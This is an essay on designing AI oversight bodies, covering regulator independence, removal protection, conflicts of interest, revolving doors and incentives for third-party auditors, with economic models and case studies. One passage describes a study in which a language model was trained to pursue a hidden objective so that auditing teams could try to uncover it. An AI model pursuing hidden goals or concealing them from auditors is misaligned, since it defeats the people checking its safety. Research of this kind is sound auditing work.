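Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government may later have good reason to abandon a policy that was the best choice when it was announced. Economists call this time inconsistency, and inflation is the standard example. Employers and workers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. The government can then raise output for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected, which makes labour cheaper. But workers learn to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra output.

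Kenneth Rogoff proposed a remedy in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). The government should appoint a central banker who gives inflation more weight than the government itself does. In a simplified version of his model, the government wants to minimise the loss

L = (y − k)² + a × π²

Here π is inflation in per cent, y is how far output is above its normal level, k is how far above normal the government would like it to be, and a is the weight the government gives to inflation. Output depends on surprises:

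y = π − πᵉ − z

where πᵉ is the inflation people expected and z is an unpredictable shock, such as a jump in the oil price.

Let k = 2 and a = 1, with no shocks at first. If people expect no inflation and the government causes none, the government's loss is 4. It can cut the loss to 2 by causing 1% inflation, which raises output by 1%. Everyone can foresee this, so expected inflation rises to 2%, the point at which the government has nothing to gain from another surprise. Output is then back to normal, and the loss is 8, twice what it would have been if the government could have kept a promise of no inflation.

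If a central banker who puts a weight of b on inflation decides, average inflation falls to k/b. But a banker who cares more about inflation does less to soften a recession, so the shocks matter again. The table shows the government's average loss, by its own standards, when z is equally likely to be 2 or −2.

| Banker's weight on inflation (b) | Average inflation | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|
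| 1, the same as the government's | 2% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 7.4 |
| Banker cares only about inflation | 0% | 8.0 |

The government does best with someone stricter than itself, though not with a zealot.

Releases of AI models can create the same problem. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing serious harm, the harm (H) is 1,000, and the benefit of releasing it now (B) is 40. The expected harm is 30, so a government that decides only when the model is ready will allow the release, and the public gains 10. But the developer expected this and skipped safeguards that would have reduced the risk to 1%. With them, the public would have gained 30. An official who weighs harm twice as heavily as the government has a blocking threshold of 2% and would refuse the model. If the developer expects that refusal, it builds the safeguards. The drawback is that when no safeguard would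 have helped, the official blocks a release that would have left the public 10 better off.

This only works if the official keeps her job. The developer knows that a government able to dismiss her just before she decides will be tempted to do so.

### The evidence from central banks, and where the analogy fails

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without visibly slower growth or higher unemployment. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) looked at up to 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor lost the job was a more informative measure.

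Independence may not have caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that some countries have a financial industry that opposes inflation and is strong enough to get both low inflation and an independent bank. Campillo and Miron (1997) found no clear link once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. But Klomp and de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies and found a real effect, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The Bank of England unexpectedly got control of interest rates in May 1997, and the future inflation implied by bond prices fell within days. A new government had also just taken office, but the fall is still better evidence of causation than a comparison of countries.

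The effect is probably real, but Posen's objection should worry anyone who wants to copy the model. A law may protect an overseer only while some powerful group wants it to. Frontier AI lacks a group that is as well organised as bondholders and gains from caution, although banks that fear cyberattacks could become one.

The analogy with central banks fails more badly on measurement. Statisticians publish inflation every month, and almost everyone accepts the figure. A government can therefore set a target, leave the central bank alone, and check later whether the bank met it. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe this way. An official who approves models too readily or blocks too many may go ten years without a catastrophe. Governments therefore can't choose candidates by their record on catastrophes or fairly dismiss anyone for missing a target.

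An AI oversight body could test its officials' judgement by publishing their forecasts of relatively frequent events, such as how soon users will find a way around a new safeguard, and having outsiders score them. However, officials who forecast small failures well might still misjudge rare, very large ones.

### Nominations, boards and terms

A minister who appoints a sympathetic overseer has no need to threaten them later, and rules against dismissal then protect the wrong person. Some laws therefore involve other people in the choice. When the head of the GAO leaves, a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates. The president nominates someone, who need not be on the list, and the Senate votes. The head serves a single 15-year term and cannot be reappointed, which removes a common reason to please the people who make appointments.

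A board takes longer to replace than a single director, whom a president can replace in a day if the law allows it. If a board's five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a new president has to wait until the third year to appoint a majority. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms that end two years apart, so a president can count on only two vacancies in a four-year term. Resignations often speed up turnover.

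A board can also be harder to pressure than a single director. Suppose each member of a five-person board has a 20% chance of giving in, independently of the others. A majority will give in only about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single director with the same chance. This advantage depends on members being more likely to hold firm than to give in. If each has a 60% chance of giving in, a majority will do so 68% of the time, which is worse than a single director. The advantage also shrinks if the members all fear the same president, because they will not decide independently.

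Boards are slower, and it is harder to know whom to blame for a bad decision. The chair of an AI oversight board could have the power to impose an emergency delay that ends after a week unless a majority of the board confirms it.

### Removal protection in the United States

A fixed term offers little protection if a president can end it early. American law on this point changed completely in June 2026.

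In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it held that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) merely because they disagreed. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court upheld this limit because it thought the FTC's work was more like a court's or a legislature's than the executive's. Congress gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of agencies.

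President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He cited none of the legal grounds for removal and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that because the Constitution grants executive power to one president, the president must be able to remove at will anyone who uses that power on his behalf. It counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing companies as uses of executive power. The court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

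The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of other agencies without cause. The dissenting justices list the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies at risk, according to DLA Piper (2026). A federal AI agency of the kind Amodei wants would be in the same position, since blocking a release is clearly an executive power.

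The Federal Reserve is the exception. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. On the same day as the FTC ruling, the court voted five to four to let her stay while she challenged the dismissal. The majority upheld the governors' protection because the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the first two national banks, which the founding generation had kept apart from politics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the court also held that a governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

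Justices on both sides found the two rulings hard to reconcile. Sonia Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should be exempt, and called the FTC decision "grievously wrong" in a dissent quoted by Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority on the FTC, saw "serious tension" between the rulings. Scholars have been harsher. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* accuses the majority of choosing its historical evidence to suit its conclusion. Those designing an AI oversight body cannot expect the monetary policy exception to cover it, because AI oversight has no precedent from the 1790s.

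### What American law still allows

The court left room for bodies without executive power. Its opinion mentions powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress do its own work. Congress could therefore put a testing institute in the legislative branch, beside the GAO, protect its director from dismissal and have it publish its risk estimates. The institute could not block a model. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the court refused to let the head of the GAO exercise executive power because Congress can remove him. Even ordering a developer to hand over a model might count as executive, so a congressional committee might have to issue the subpoena itself.

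The Congressional Research Service suggests that, for an agency that can block models, Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before the agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. It warns that such rules might make an agency slow or unable to act.

For AI, the effect of dismissing members would depend on whether developers need approval before releasing a model. If they may release it unless the agency objects, a president who wants faster releases could dismiss members until too few remained to object. If they must wait for approval, the same dismissals would stop all releases, so the president would have a reason to keep the board staffed. Approving a model that evaluators consider dangerous should likewise require a supermajority, because requiring one to block the model would help whoever wanted faster releases. A president could still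 replace the members who voted no, but would need the Senate to confirm their successors.

When the Supreme Court strikes down a protection against dismissal, it usually leaves the agency's other powers in place, so the president gains control of an agency that Congress meant to be independent. Congress could prepare for this by stating in an AI law that the agency's power to exempt developers from tests lapses if its members lose their protection. The tests would then apply to every developer, and the president could not grant exemptions as favours.

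The ruling does not bind other countries or the states, which can protect their own regulators from dismissal. It would affect a FINRA-style body indirectly, through the SEC commissioners who would supervise it. Its effect on the evaluators themselves is less clear. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court did not settle whether a president can directly dismiss officials appointed by an agency head, and that the court's reasoning may also affect civil servants.

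### The democratic objection

Chief Justice Roberts defended the ruling on democratic grounds, writing that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that agencies protected from the president often just become more obedient to Congress.

This objection is stronger for AI than for central banking. People broadly agree that high inflation is bad, but they disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress or a national lead in AI. Unelected experts have no special authority on that question, though they do know more than voters about whether a safeguard works.

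One answer is to divide the decision between elected politicians and protected officials. In the blocking-threshold model, the politicians would decide how to value the harm (H) and the benefit (B), and the officials would estimate the probability of the harm (p). This division also fits what the Supreme Court still allows, since an institute that only estimates risk needs no executive power. However, politicians could ignore the estimate.

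Canada lets politicians win such a dispute openly. Since 1967 its finance minister has been able to overrule the central bank by giving the governor a written directive, which the government must publish. No minister has ever issued one. A minister who overruled an AI body in this way would take the blame if the model then caused harm. Replacing the head of the body is less conspicuous, and it also influences whoever comes next. *A President Unbound*, a California Law Review critique of *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), quotes the case on the "coercive influence" of the power to dismiss. The power can have this influence even if no one uses it.

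In January 2025, British ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and Marcus Bokkerink stepped down as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority less than halfway through his five-year term. The government appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. The authority was then investigating cloud computing, in which Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers. Because Bokkerink formally stepped down, the government never had to show legal grounds for dismissing him.

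The authority's later decisions do not clearly show capture. In March 2025 it dropped its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and critics linked this to the change of chair. But under Bokkerink it had already let through Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and in July 2025 an independent group within the authority recommended investigating the market power of Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. The change of chair may have had a larger effect on other British regulators, who learned that a chair could lose the job without breaking any rule.

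### Officials who move to industry

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, some of whom later join law firms that apply for patents for clients, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). The study found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join. The effect was strongest when the firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

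Patent offices are a good place to test this because examiners handle many similar applications and have little choice about which ones they get, so it is unlikely that firms simply brought better inventions to the examiners they later hired. According to the study, the pattern still only suggests capture. Some examiners may have shared a firm's view of what deserves a patent before they thought of working there.

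Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Among SEC lawyers who had brought cases over misleading accounts, those who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had, on the whole, been tougher than their colleagues. A law firm wants to hire people who know how to win, and an SEC lawyer can show that skill by winning against the firm's clients. Lawyers based in Washington, where personal connections may be worth more, showed signs of leniency.

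The two results are compatible because an SEC lawyer's skill is visible in court, while almost nobody except the applicant notices when a patent examiner is generous. An AI evaluator's work is partly visible and partly hidden. Breaking a famous model's safeguards and publishing the method impresses potential employers, including the developer. Agreeing to a shorter test or softening a sentence in a confidential report pleases the developer without anyone else learning of it. An oversight body can publish who tested what and keep its drafts for later inspection. It should also require at least two people to approve any change in a test's scope, where leniency would be easiest to hide.

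### Shares in developers

Many AI researchers own shares in the companies they have worked for, and these can be worth far more than a public salary. Suppose an official holds $2 million of shares in one developer. If the official delays its next model and the share price falls by 2% as a result, the official loses $40,000, which is part of K.

Recusal, the usual remedy when an official owns shares in a developer, keeps her out of decisions about that company. This is not enough in an industry with so few competitors, because any decision about one frontier developer affects the others. If an official holds $2 million in shares and delaying a rival's model raises their value by 1%, she gains $20,000 by blocking that model. If she recused herself from every decision that affected her shares, she would have very little left to do.

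Officials who decide on releases should sell their shares in all frontier developers and in companies whose value depends heavily on them, such as Nvidia. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings and for those who get a waiver. It also lets them postpone the tax on shares that ethics rules require them to sell. Without that relief, a large tax bill could deter good candidates.

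Shares in an unlisted developer are harder to sell because the company usually has to approve the buyer. A blind trust, in which someone else manages an official's investments, doesn't help much if she knows it holds shares it cannot sell. The developer could buy the shares back before she starts work, but a generous price would be a gift from the company she is about to oversee. The law could set the price at what outside investors paid in the most recent sale.

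### Cooling-off periods and pay

American cooling-off rules mainly restrict lobbying. Former federal employees may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on, and senior ones may not lobby their old agency for a year. They can usually still take a job at a company they oversaw. An evaluator could test a developer's model in March and work for the developer in April, as long as she didn't contact her former colleagues on its behalf.

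Employees must also recuse themselves once they start discussing a job with a company. Tabakovic and Wollmann's results suggest that recusal at that point is too late, since examiners were lenient towards firms that had not yet made them an offer. A ban on working for any frontier developer for a year after leaving would address the problem before those discussions begin. Employees could still hope for a job, but one that is uncertain and a year away gives them less reason to be lenient today.

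Twelve months is also long enough for most technical secrets to go out of date in an industry that releases models every few weeks, but knowledge of how the body chooses its secret tests would stay useful for longer.

A ban without pay mostly punishes people who can't afford a year without income. If a body with a $100 million budget lost ten evaluators a year to developers, paying each of them $250,000 to wait would take 2.5% of its budget. The body could shorten the ban for administrative staff, who have less to offer a developer.

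Public bodies can't match the developers' pay. Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each in 2025. But public bodies can exempt specialists from ordinary civil-service pay scales, as the Federal Reserve and the SEC do, and compete for people who already want to do this work. A higher salary also makes a later job at a developer less attractive, although the effect is probably small when the pay gap is this large.

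### How many experts a strict rule would exclude

Strict rules on conflicts of interest can leave a body with too few people who understand the technology. Votes by the FDA's outside advisers provide some evidence of how much conflicts matter. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 advisory meetings. At least one participant had disclosed a conflict at 73% of them. Leaving out the votes of people with conflicts would have made many results less favourable to the drug but would not have changed the majority's decision at any meeting.

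Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied more than 15,000 such votes. Advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to favour it, but those with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. If the same is true in AI, an expert who consults for all the main developers is less of a danger than one who owns shares in one of them. But neither study could detect a bias that all the advisers shared, and an AI expert with many clients might favour the whole industry over the public.

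The European Union requires members of the scientific panel that advises its AI Office and national authorities to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, urged the Commission to apply this rule rigorously. It objected to the AI Act's wording on actively managing conflicts of interest, arguing that AI companies had spent so much on academic research that conflicts had to be eliminated instead. It also warned that developers would challenge the Commission's decisions in court if the panel was not impartial, as a drug company had successfully done in March 2024.

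ICCL thought there would be enough candidates, because European governments already fund excellent researchers. If there were a shortage, it suggested putting experts with conflicts of interest on the separate advisory forum, where industry already has seats. This division is sensible because the oversight body can hear from people with a stake in the outcome without letting them sign its findings.

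The Commission filled the panel with 60 experts on two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Their backgrounds include frontier AI and industry, so the independence rule evidently did not exclude everyone who had worked with companies. The 60 may not have been the best available, though, and government institutes that need full-time staff will find recruitment harder than this part-time panel did. The short terms are also a weakness, because a member who hopes for reappointment has a reason not to embarrass the Commission.

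### The chair of Siemens as an EU adviser

In June 2026, around the time it announced the panel, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its first special envoy for industrial AI. He chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering group Siemens. He advises the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible for technology, and will write a report on industrial AI. His remit includes data centres and semiconductors, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*.

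Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment of the EU's new AI adviser, partly because he remained chair of Siemens (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI*). Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, pointed out that Siemens sells equipment for data centres and had lobbied to exempt industry from the AI Act's stricter rules (Bluewin, *New AI advisor to the EU*). Forty-one centre-left members had also raised concerns (Euronews, 2026).

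The Commission replied that there were safeguards. Snabe would suspend his work on several other boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place to prevent* (2026). A suspension is a weaker safeguard than a resignation because he can expect to return to the same companies within a year. A spokesperson declined to describe the other precautions, citing data protection.

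The Commission applied its strict rule to 60 scientists and a much looser one to Snabe, who has direct access to President von der Leyen. In defence of the appointment, Snabe is an unpaid adviser who cannot block or approve anything, and having run large companies, he knows why factories are slow to adopt AI. The Commission also pointed out that his report would be public. But an adviser helps decide which questions officials consider, and a published report does not reveal what he told von der Leyen in private.

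The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, first intervened on 10 September because the Commission had not answered the campaigners' June letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). By November she was examining the appointment itself, in the case *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations and its Rules* (European Ombudsman, 2026). UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair’s appointment as AI envoy* reports that she will examine whether the Commission properly identified, assessed and managed any conflict of interest, and that the Commission had refused to give members of parliament and Politico some of the documents. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission but cannot overturn the appointment, and Snabe's term may end before she finishes. The Commission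 could have avoided much of this by publishing his declaration of interests and the safeguards on the day it appointed him.

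## Choosing and paying private auditors

An oversight body can apply strict rules to its own officials and still depend on outsiders for much of its evidence. Few governments employ enough specialists to test every frontier model, so many current plans give part of the work to third-party auditors, outside organisations that check whether a developer's safety claims are accurate and its controls are as described. The developer would usually choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a financial interest in the findings, because it may lose the client if its report is unwelcome.

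### When it pays to shade a report

An auditor shades a report by making it more favourable than the evidence warrants, perhaps by running fewer tests or softening a conclusion. In a simple model, an auditor that cares only about money shades its report when

q × F > d × L

- q is the chance that an honest report loses the client, on top of the chance of losing it anyway.
- F is the future fees the client would pay.
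- d is the chance that somebody detects the shading.
- L is what the auditor then loses in fines, damages and other business.

Suppose q is 0.6, F is $8 million, d is 0.05 and L is $40 million. Honesty costs the auditor $4.8 million on average and shading costs it $2 million, so the auditor is better off shading. A regulator that relied on penalties alone would have to raise L above $96 million to change this.

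Random assignment of auditors lowers q, because the developer can no longer replace an auditor it dislikes. Re-checks, in which someone else repeats part of the audit, raise d. The table uses assumed values of q = 0.1 with random assignment and d = 0.3 with re-checks. The last column is for a small auditor with only $10 million to lose.

| Rule | Cost of honesty (q × F) | Cost of shading, L = $40 million | Cost of shading, L = $10 million |
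|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no re-checks | $4.8 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Random assignment only | $0.8 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Re-checks only | $4.8 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| Both | $0.8 million | $12 million | $3 million |

Either change is enough to keep the larger auditor honest, but the smaller one needs both. This matters for AI because many organisations that assess models are small and easily become dependent on one company (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

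Auditors also care about doing good work, and few set out to deceive anyone. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most of the bias is unconscious. An accountant who wants to keep a client reads ambiguous evidence in the client's favour and believes the result. If they are right, removing the auditor's stake in the result would do more than heavier penalties, which will have little effect on auditors who don't realise they are biased.

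### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tried both changes on real auditors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 of these plants, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected about half the plants for a new set of rules:

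- Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from a better choice of auditor.

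The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear once the regulator had accurate readings.

The experiment cannot show how much each rule contributed. It introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, then added accuracy pay a year later. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect. Two years may also be too short for plants to learn how to influence an auditor they did not choose. Gujarat nevertheless found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment across the scheme in 2015.

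AI audits are harder to re-check than pollution audits. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. Two good evaluators may disagree about a model because one of them thought of a better attack, so a mismatch is weaker evidence that the first auditor shaded its results. The developer may also have changed the model since the audit, so an oversight body would have to require the developer to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested.

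One solution is to test auditors on models with known flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. An oversight body could include such a model among an auditor's ordinary assignments without warning. A failure would not prove dishonesty, but an auditor that repeatedly missed planted flaws should lose work whatever the reason, and that threat would discourage shortcuts.

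### Credit ratings and company accounts

Until about 1970, the main American rating agencies sold their bond ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Because Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

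The issuer-pays model did the most harm in the market for mortgage securities before 2008. A few banks created most of these products and could take them to a rival agency, so both q and F were large. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The fees explain only part of this failure. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and many investors with no fee at stake made the same mistake.

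In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to structured finance products, instead of letting issuers choose the agencies. The final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never set up the board, so issuers still choose and pay them. Charging investors again would create other problems, because ratings are easy to copy, and a large investor that wants to hold a risky bond may prefer a generous rating.

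The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In the previous year, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. The scandal ended Andersen, which is about as large a penalty as an audit firm can face, but the risk of it did not deter the people who approved the accounts. Enron was the biggest client of Andersen's Houston office, so partners there had much more to gain from keeping it than the worldwide firm did. An AI auditor should therefore not let the pay or promotion of the person who signs a report depend on one developer.

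In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, which lowers F. It gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors and required the lead partner to hand over to a colleague after five years. A company that hires a member of its audit team as a senior finance executive must also change audit firms unless it waits a year before hiring them. The same law created the PCAOB, whose inspections of audit firms raised d.

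Congress still lets each company choose and pay its own audit firm. When the PCAOB considered making companies change firms periodically, the House voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid it, and the board dropped the idea. The European Union has required such changes since 2016, usually after ten years. In 2024, American inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39% of the audits inspected. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so this figure overstates the problem, but it also shows how much poor work goes unnoticed unless someone re-checks it.

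### What the White House accord leaves open

The White House accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 would bring this kind of auditing to AI. It describes four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

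The accord lacks almost all the safeguards that would make outside auditors independent. According to the National Law Review, it sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. It also does not say that the government will select or approve auditors. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the government has not appointed a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. For now, each developer can choose its own auditor, decide the audit's scope and keep the report private.

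The accord also gives the auditor a narrow task. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the clause, under which the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended. If its policy is to block only the crudest requests for help with a biological weapon, and its filter does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works. An audit meant to protect the public also has to judge whether the controls are strong enough.

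Audit firms have been among the critics. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it could probably meet these rules more easily than a new competitor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) is more open about auditors' own interest, arguing that a credible market also protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

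This is Stigler's theory of regulation applied to auditors, since licensing rules can keep out rivals. The case for minimum standards is still sound, because if a developer can always find a cheaper and less curious auditor, q is high for every careful one. Lawmakers should accept that case but be wary of standards that match the certificates existing firms already sell, because a small non-profit may know more than a large accountancy firm about how a model could deceive its testers.

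### Evaluators in developers' offices

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the accord by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could see internal models, training records and near misses that someone visiting for three weeks with a list of questions would not. That should raise d, because it is harder to hide evidence from someone who is there every day.

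But both promises are voluntary. Unless a contract or a law says otherwise, each company can still decide whom to admit and when the visit ends. A promise of access also does not settle who pays the evaluators or whether they may publish a finding the company disputes. The evaluators' employer would have an especially large q if the developer could end a long and prestigious placement after one bad report. A credible contract would run for a fixed term, let the evaluator take serious concerns directly to a government body, and require the company to announce and explain any early termination.

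Banks have had government examiners on their premises for decades, with mixed results. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that they had been too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him that capture had set in within weeks of examiners starting work on site. This happened even though the examiners did not depend on the banks for their pay. An AI evaluator embedded at a developer would face the same social pressure and might also hope for a job there. Moving evaluators between developers every year or so would help, although each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

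California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September telling a state agency to study whether independent verifiers could work on site at frontier developers. The agency's recommendations were due by 16 November, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### California's two laws

Newsom had signed two laws on AI auditors nine days earlier. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws define what makes an auditor respectable more than they change who controls auditors. The table draws on the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

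| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A voluntary state designation for expert "independent verification organizations" | A compulsory register for anyone who sells audits of controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who selects the auditor | Not specified, so in practice the developer | Not specified, so in practice the developer |
| Who pays | The developer may pay market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result | The developer may pay reasonable compensation |
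| Which conflicts count | Operational or management dependence on the developer, and financial ties that affect judgement | Ties that would reasonably be expected to impair independence; auditing one's own work; seeking a job with the developer during the audit; assigning staff who were responsible for the same matter at the developer in the past 12 months |

The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result prevents the crudest abuse, but it hardly affects q, because a developer can pay a strict auditor in full this year and hire a lenient one next year. The developer can also skip the audit entirely, since SB 813 does not require audits.

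AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with developers became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Earlier drafts would have stopped auditors from working for a developer for 12 months after auditing it. In the final version, an individual only has to avoid job talks during the audit and could apply for a job once it ends. Accountants licensed in California can follow their own profession's standards instead of the new law's independence rules. Those standards are demanding, but accountants wrote them mainly for financial accounts.

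Detecting violations by auditors will depend largely on complaints. The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of a violation, and the law protects employees who make one, but it does not provide for random re-checks. The auditor must give its audit report to the developer and has no duty to publish it. Auditors have to keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, so the agency could later write a regulation that lets a second team repeat a random sample of audits. Auditors must also list any gaps in the evidence or access they had, so that team would know where to start.

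Developers who volunteer for an audit under an SB 813 standard get a limited legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This limit is sensible because a stronger reward would make a lenient report more valuable to the developer, but it leaves courts to tell good audits from bad ones.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime. Supporting them committed OpenAI to little, as neither law forces it to hire anyone. Late amendments to SB 813 had removed a proposed state commission and the duty to develop minimum safety standards. BSA welcomed those changes but still called a state framework for verifiers premature. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney,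 who wrote SB 813, describes what remains as a "voluntary flexible framework".

The governor's order moved much of the timetable forward from 2028 and 2029 to 2027. California will therefore have official lists of auditors before it has decided whether developers must use them. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up audits of frontier developers, in SB 315. In any state, requiring audits would prevent developers from declining them, but developers could still look for the most lenient auditor unless the law also dealt with how auditors are chosen.

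### Rules that evaluators propose for themselves

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, proposes stricter rules than California's. It calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods in both directions between developers and auditors. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Developers could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the developer's.

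The paper also defines four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief test from a deep investigation. The first level matches the best current practice. The paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the organisation as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out the third or fourth. If a government requires an "independent audit" without naming a level, it may get a first-level audit and mistake it for a fourth-level one.

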